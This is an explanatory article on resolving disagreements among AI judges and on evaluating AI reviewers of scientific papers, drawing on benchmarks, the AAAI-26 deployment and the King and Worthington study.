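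Five experts trained in physics checked a selection of the final grades. They agreed with 81.8% of 192 decisions, and with 75.9% of those on criteria linked to the level. These rates may understate overall accuracy, because the researchers chose consequential criteria rather than a random sample. But Mao and colleagues compared only the final grades with the experts' verdicts, so the study doesn't show how much adjudication improved the grades. The same model also works at every stage and is likely to repeat some of its own mistakes. A different model, or a person, would be a better adjudicator for important cases.

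A team can decide which disputes are material by calculating the result under each verdict. Suppose an answer needs 0.60 to pass, and the judges dispute a criterion worth 0.10. If the answer scores 0.85 with the criterion and 0.75 without it, it passes either way, and the team can record the split. If it scores 0.65 with the criterion and 0.55 without it, the team has to resolve the dispute. A dispute over a mandatory criterion is always material.

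Adjudication that starts from disputes has a large gap because it misses errors that all the judges share. In Kohli's main dataset, an adjudicator who looked only at split votes would not have seen the 29 items on which all nine judges gave the same wrong answer. Someone should therefore also check a random sample of unanimous verdicts.

### A decision procedure

Suppose three judges apply five criteria to 200 of the shop's answers, and they split on 120 of the resulting 1,000 decisions. The counts below are invented, but the order of the steps would suit most teams.

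1. **Check the conditions.** Make sure that every judge had the same rubric and documents, and rerun the disputed verdicts. One judge had an old returns policy, and 20 splits disappear when it gets the current one. That leaves 100.
2. **Look for a criterion that attracts disputes.** Sixty of the 100 splits concern "explains how to return the item". The judges' reasons show that they differ over the receipt.
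3. **Ask people which reading is right.** Two members of staff judge 15 of the disputed answers without seeing the judges' verdicts. If they agree, the person responsible for the rubric writes their reading into the criterion. If they don't, that person either chooses a rule or lets the rubric accept both verdicts.
4. **Test the new wording on other answers.** Measure the judges' agreement with one another and with the staff. If only the first improves, the rewrite may have fixed the wrong reading. Here both improve, and rerunning the judges on the original answers removes 50 of the 60 splits, which leaves 50 in all.
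5. **Separate the disputes that matter.** For 38 of the 50, the answer passes or fails whichever verdict is right. Use the majority verdict for these and keep the split on record. If a labelled sample shows that one judge is more accurate than the majority, use that judge instead.
6. **Share evidence before opinions.** For the other 12, show each judge the passages that the others cited, without their verdicts. A judge that changes its mind must name the passage responsible. This settles four.
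7. **Adjudicate the rest.** A person decides the last eight from the policy and the rubric, and may leave a case unresolved. If a ruling settles a general question, add it to the next version of the rubric and rejudge the answers it affects.
8. **Check unanimous verdicts.** Have a person review 100 at random. Even if none is wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%.
9. **Report the first round.** Publish the judges' agreement before any discussion or adjudication, along with the number of disputes settled at each step. Agreement after those steps mostly reflects the procedure and says little about how reliable the judges are.

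## AI reviewers of scientific papers

Scientific peer review works much like a panel of judges. At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, about four researchers assess each paper against published guidelines. The authors reply, and a senior researcher weighs the arguments in a "meta-review" and recommends a decision. A reviewer agent can replace one of these people or add its own review. Some reviewers already have AI write their reviews unofficially. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei et al., 2026) reports that a detector classified 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated.

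To evaluate an AI reviewer, someone has to judge its reviews with a rubric for reviews, which is different from the guidelines for judging papers.

### From guidelines to a checklist for one paper

ReviewGrounder is an AI reviewer with its own benchmark, ReviewBench. In *REVIEWGROUNDER*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) used the reviewer guidelines of the ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences, along with feedback from experts, to write eight general criteria for a good review. The benchmark converts each criterion into a short checklist for the paper under review.

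Suppose someone wrote up the earlier example's trial of 60-day returns for headphones as a paper. The items in the right-hand column are invented:

| General criterion | Possible item for a review of this paper |
|---|---|
| Accuracy about the core contribution | States that the paper tests whether a longer return period raises headphone sales |
| Interpretation of results | Treats the 4% rise as a three-month result for one product |
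| Comparison with other work | Compares the trial with earlier studies of return policies |
| Criticism based on evidence | Ties any doubt about the stores to the paper's account of how it chose them |
| Clarity of criticism | Names the missing analysis, such as the cost of extra returns |
| Completeness | Covers the design, the sales figures and the lack of cost data |
| Constructive tone | Suggests how to fix the main weaknesses |
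| False or contradictory claims (a penalty) | Claims that the trial had no comparison stores |

In the first step of the conversion, a language model merges the paper's human reviews (at least three) into a single reference review. In the second, another model, GPT-OSS-120B, writes the checklists from the paper, the general criteria and the reference review. Each checklist item must be based on something in the paper and be checkable on its own. The reference review is included so that the checklists cover the issues the human reviewers raised, but the model is not supposed to copy its wording.

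GPT-OSS-120B also does the scoring. It gives 0, 1 or 2 points on each of the first seven criteria and 0, -1 or -2 for false claims, so a review can score from -2 to 14. As in other rubrics that add up points, strengths can offset faults. A review with severe false claims can still score 12, the same as an accurate review that ignores all earlier work, so an editor would want to see the penalty separately.

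ReviewGrounder drafts a review with a small model, and three agents then improve it by searching for related papers, checking the method and checking the results. A final agent combines their work. On ReviewBench, ReviewGrounder beat systems built on larger models, including GPT-4.1. But GPT-OSS-120B, which wrote the checklists and scored the reviews, also powers ReviewGrounder's checking stage. The final agent uses the eight general criteria too, though it isn't given the paper's checklist. Some of the lead may therefore come from the reviewer and the judge looking for the same things.

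### When the human reviews are incomplete or wrong

ReviewBench uses human reviews to determine what a review should cover, but Deng, Ke and colleagues (2026) found in *CoCoReviewBench* that human reviews are an unreliable guide to this. The team sorted the comments on 3,900 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS into 23 subcategories, such as the originality of the method and the quality of the experiments. On average, a single reviewer covered 5.1 subcategories, and all of a paper's reviewers together covered 9.2. If an AI reviewer made a sound point in a subcategory the human reviewers hadn't covered, a simple comparison with their reviews would count it as a mistake.

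CoCoReviewBench deals with this by skipping. It scores an AI review only in subcategories where at least one person commented on that paper.

The benchmark uses disagreements in peer review to filter out incorrect comments. Language models split the human reviews into single opinions, group those about the same point and look for conflicts between two reviewers or between a reviewer and the authors. If there is a conflict, the benchmark keeps the side that the meta-review supports. For example, a reviewer might complain that the headphone trial had no comparison stores, and the authors might reply that it had 40. If the meta-review accepts the reply, the benchmark removes the complaint from the reference. When several correct opinions make the same point, it keeps only the longest. It then splits and sorts the AI review in the same way and compares it with the remaining opinions, one subcategory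 at a time.

In 76% of papers, the method found at least one incorrect opinion in a dispute between a reviewer and the authors, usually because the reviewer had misunderstood or overlooked something. Disputes between reviewers revealed errors in 22% of papers. Deng and colleagues also found that AI reviewers were correct less often than people and prone to making things up, though models that reason before answering supported their comments better.

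Skipping subcategories is fair to the AI reviewer, but it leaves about 60% of them unscored for a typical paper. An AI reviewer could add most to the human reviews in those subcategories, but nobody would notice if it were wrong there. An error that no author or reviewer disputed also stays in the reference. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the meta-review is only a coarse guide to who was right.

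### One AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers gave each of the 22,977 submissions that went to full review one clearly labelled AI review, alongside at least two human ones. The AI review gave no score or recommendation, and it replaced no human reviewer.

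The system examined each paper in five stages, which covered its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check the evaluations and mathematics, and search for published work when assessing significance. It then wrote a review, criticised its draft for unsupported claims and inconsistencies with the paper, and revised it. Another automatic check looked for problems such as text that revealed the authors' names, and a person inspected the serious cases. All the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper.

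Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 errors that a language model had planted in published papers. By another model's count, the reviews identified 63.9% of them, compared with 42.9% for reviews from a single prompt. The system did worst on errors involving significance. The stage devoted to significance caught 53% of these errors, but the finished reviews left some of them out and mentioned only 45%.

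The organisers surveyed authors and members of the programme committee, who rated reviews on a five-point scale. AI reviews scored higher than human reviews on six of nine qualities. The largest leads were for identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points nobody had considered (0.61). Respondents also found AI reviews more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points), to contain technical errors of their own (0.22) and to make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

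In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI reviews judged a paper's novelty, significance and impact poorly. Other complaints were nitpicking and excessive length. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found something a person would have had difficulty catching, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a person would probably have caught.

Several features of the survey could have favoured the AI reviews. Respondents knew which reviews were AI-written and chose whether to answer. Only the human reviews came with ratings that could get a paper rejected, so disappointed authors had more reason to resent them. Consistent with this, authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. But resentment can't be the whole explanation, because authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough.

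### King and Worthington's comparison with paid experts

In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) removed the labels and used stronger human reviews for comparison. Their 124 manuscripts came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to write long, constructive reviews of drafts before journal submission. There were 134 human reviews, because ten manuscripts had two. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% had rated their review's quality as high or very high.

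Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript twice, once with the human reviewers' instructions and no tools (the "matched" condition) and once with a purpose-written prompt and web search (the "tuned" condition). GPT-5.5 then compared the human and AI reviews in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. Three former editors of leading journals also compared some of the pairs without knowing who wrote each review.

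Most of the counts below come from EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports the check with the manuscript.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 compares the reviews alone | AI preferred in 132 of 134 pairs, with two undecided |
| GPT-5.5 also has the manuscript | AI preferred in at least 132 of 134 pairs |
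| Three former editors judge ten pairs each | AI preferred in 26 of 30 judgments |
| Claims that the manuscript contradicts | 57 of 1,039 (5.5%) for AI in the matched condition, 152 of 956 (15.9%) for people |

The result in the last row is the reverse of what Deng and colleagues found about correctness. The two studies used different papers, models and definitions of an error, so both results could be right.

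The computational biologist Heng Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that an AI did much of the judging and that AI models think alike. Li also argues that the editors could not assess scientific depth, because they had not read the papers as closely as an author or a dedicated reviewer would. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, adds that the papers were mostly quantitative. Erz also complains that a model chose the areas in which the reviews were compared, and that nobody measured whether people would have chosen the same ones. That objection applies less to the editors' verdicts, which were about the reviews as a whole.

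King and Worthington anticipated the first objection in the paper's revised version of 28 October, three days before Li wrote. They chose a judge from a different company than the reviewer, rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, and checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. They also say they did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers.

### Could models simply prefer each other's reviews?

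A judge that always preferred AI-written reviews would have produced the same 132 wins, no matter how good the human reviews were. So GPT-5.5's verdicts alone can't show how large the difference in quality was.

The editors' verdicts are a better test. If the two kinds of review were equally good and only AI judges favoured the AI ones, the editors should have split about evenly. Instead, they favoured the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. If the judgments were independent, chance would produce 26 or more about three times in 100,000. They may not be independent, since the editors may all have seen the same ten pairs, but even with only ten independent judgments, eight or more would favour the AI review only about 5% of the time. A preference that only models share is therefore unlikely to explain the direction of the result. It could still have inflated the result's size, because the editors'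 rate of 87% has a 95% interval of roughly 70% to 95%, or wider if their judgments weren't independent.

Writing style is also unlikely to explain the AI reviews' advantage. Turner (2026) notes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the advantage remained when the human reviews were restyled, and when only reviews of similar length were compared.

Restyling doesn't change what a review says, however, and models may also agree about which points are worth making. Baumann and colleagues had AI agents review 60 ICLR papers. The agents' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. This resembles the agreement among judges that people do not share. The agents' reviews of the same paper were also more alike than people's (0.88 against 0.81 on a measure of text similarity). *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used papers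 from Nature-family journals, found that comments by two different models made the same criticism in 20.9% of comparisons, compared with 3.4% for comments by two people. GPT-5.5 may have favored Claude's criticisms partly because it would have made the same ones. Giving it the manuscript wouldn't remove that preference.

This evidence is indirect. Baumann and colleagues published before King and Worthington, and they measured how similar AI reviews are, not how an AI judge chooses between an AI review and a human one. Two models may also make the same criticism because it is correct. AI reviewers also differ in which errors they catch. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) compared six systems on errors planted in astrophysics papers, and the correlations between systems ranged from only 0.2 to 0.54.

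The count of incorrect claims depends less on taste, but it can miss weak reviews because generic comments are hard to contradict. Baumann and colleagues found the phrase "how does the method handle" in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of papers, while no phrase appeared in the ordinary ICLR reviews of even 1% of papers. A reviewer that asks safe questions will make few false claims but may miss the paper's flaws.

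Where experts have judged reviews in more depth, the AI's advantage has been smaller. In the study of Nature-family papers, 45 scientists assessed each criticism separately. Researchers at CMU (Carnegie Mellon University) report that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers and fell short on the rest. This is a demanding comparison because the top-rated reviewer is the best of several. GPT-5.2 is also older than Claude Opus 4.8.

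Li goes too far in the other direction by concluding that authors and reviewers generally prefer human reviews. The AAAI-26 survey, which Li praises for its scale, found the opposite on most qualities. King and Worthington's result is good evidence that a strong model can give better advice on a social-science draft than a well-paid expert usually does, though the near-perfect win rate probably overstates the difference. A blind comparison by the manuscripts' authors would help, although, as Li concedes, they may favour the review that requires less work.

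### Scores from AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can give good advice and still score papers unreliably, so a conference that uses AI scores to accept papers needs separate evidence that the scores are reliable. In Baumann and colleagues' test, GPT's scores averaged 7.3 and Claude's 6.1, compared with 4.3 for people. An editor who mixed AI and human scores without adjustment would favour papers that happened to get an AI reviewer.

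Baumann and colleagues also checked how well the scores in real ICLR reviews predicted acceptance, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Average scores from human-written reviews reached 0.822, and those from AI-generated reviews reached 0.710. Some of that gap is expected because most papers had more human reviews than AI ones, and averaging more scores usually improves prediction. Acceptance is also a poor measure of quality. Baumann and colleagues cite experiments at NeurIPS in which about half of the accepted papers would have had a different decision with different reviewers.

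Closeness to human scores can be misleading too. For 504 ICLR papers, *Style over Substance?* (2026) left out one human reviewer at a time and compared that person's score and the AI's score with the average of the remaining reviewers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was typically 12% of the scale away from that average, while the person left out was 17% away. But when people's scores vary widely, a reviewer that gave every paper a middling score could also come closer to the average than a person does. Claude reached only 0.71 at predicting acceptance.

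### What an editor should ask

The evidence an editor needs depends on how the journal will use the AI review. A journal that offers it as optional advice can tolerate some wrong comments because authors can ignore them, but if authors must answer every point, each bad comment wastes their time. Li describes an AI review with more than 30 bullet points and notes that no study has tested AI reviews in a normal journal cycle, where authors must reply. The editor should therefore ask for a limit on the number of comments, a ranking by importance, and permission for authors to skip the minor ones.

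The supplier should be able to show how the system performs on papers like the journal's own. A useful trial would use about 50 manuscripts that the journal has already handled and whose reviews were never published, so that the model can't have learned from them. Experts in the field would plant serious errors in some of the manuscripts and count how many the system finds. They would also check each claim in its criticisms against the text, and list the points the original reviewers raised that the system missed. The AAAI-26 results suggest testing separately how well the system assesses significance and novelty, because a good overall detection rate can hide a weakness there.

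If the system gives scores, the editor should ask to have it review each trial paper several times, and count the papers that cross the journal's threshold in some runs but not others. Superficial changes to a paper can raise the scores it gets from AI reviewers, so the editor should never accept a paper on its score alone.

It also matters whether the AI replaces a person or adds to the human reviews. One careless referee affects a handful of papers, but a model that reviews every submission to a journal will miss the same kinds of errors in all of them. A second model may help if it catches different errors, which the trial can measure. More discussion between copies of the same model is less promising, because the roundtable system described earlier had mixed results. Keeping two human reviewers, as AAAI-26 did, preserves more variety among the reviews, but only if they write theirs before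 seeing the AI's.

An editor needs to know where the manuscript goes and who is accountable for the review, and journals in the same field have different rules about this. According to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), the *Journal of Finance* lets referees use AI to draft their reports if they check the facts and remain accountable for the result. Elsevier, which publishes the *Journal of Financial Economics*, forbids referees to give an AI tool any part of the manuscript. A referee for both journals could follow one journal's rules and break the other's, so editors should include their rules in the invitation to review.
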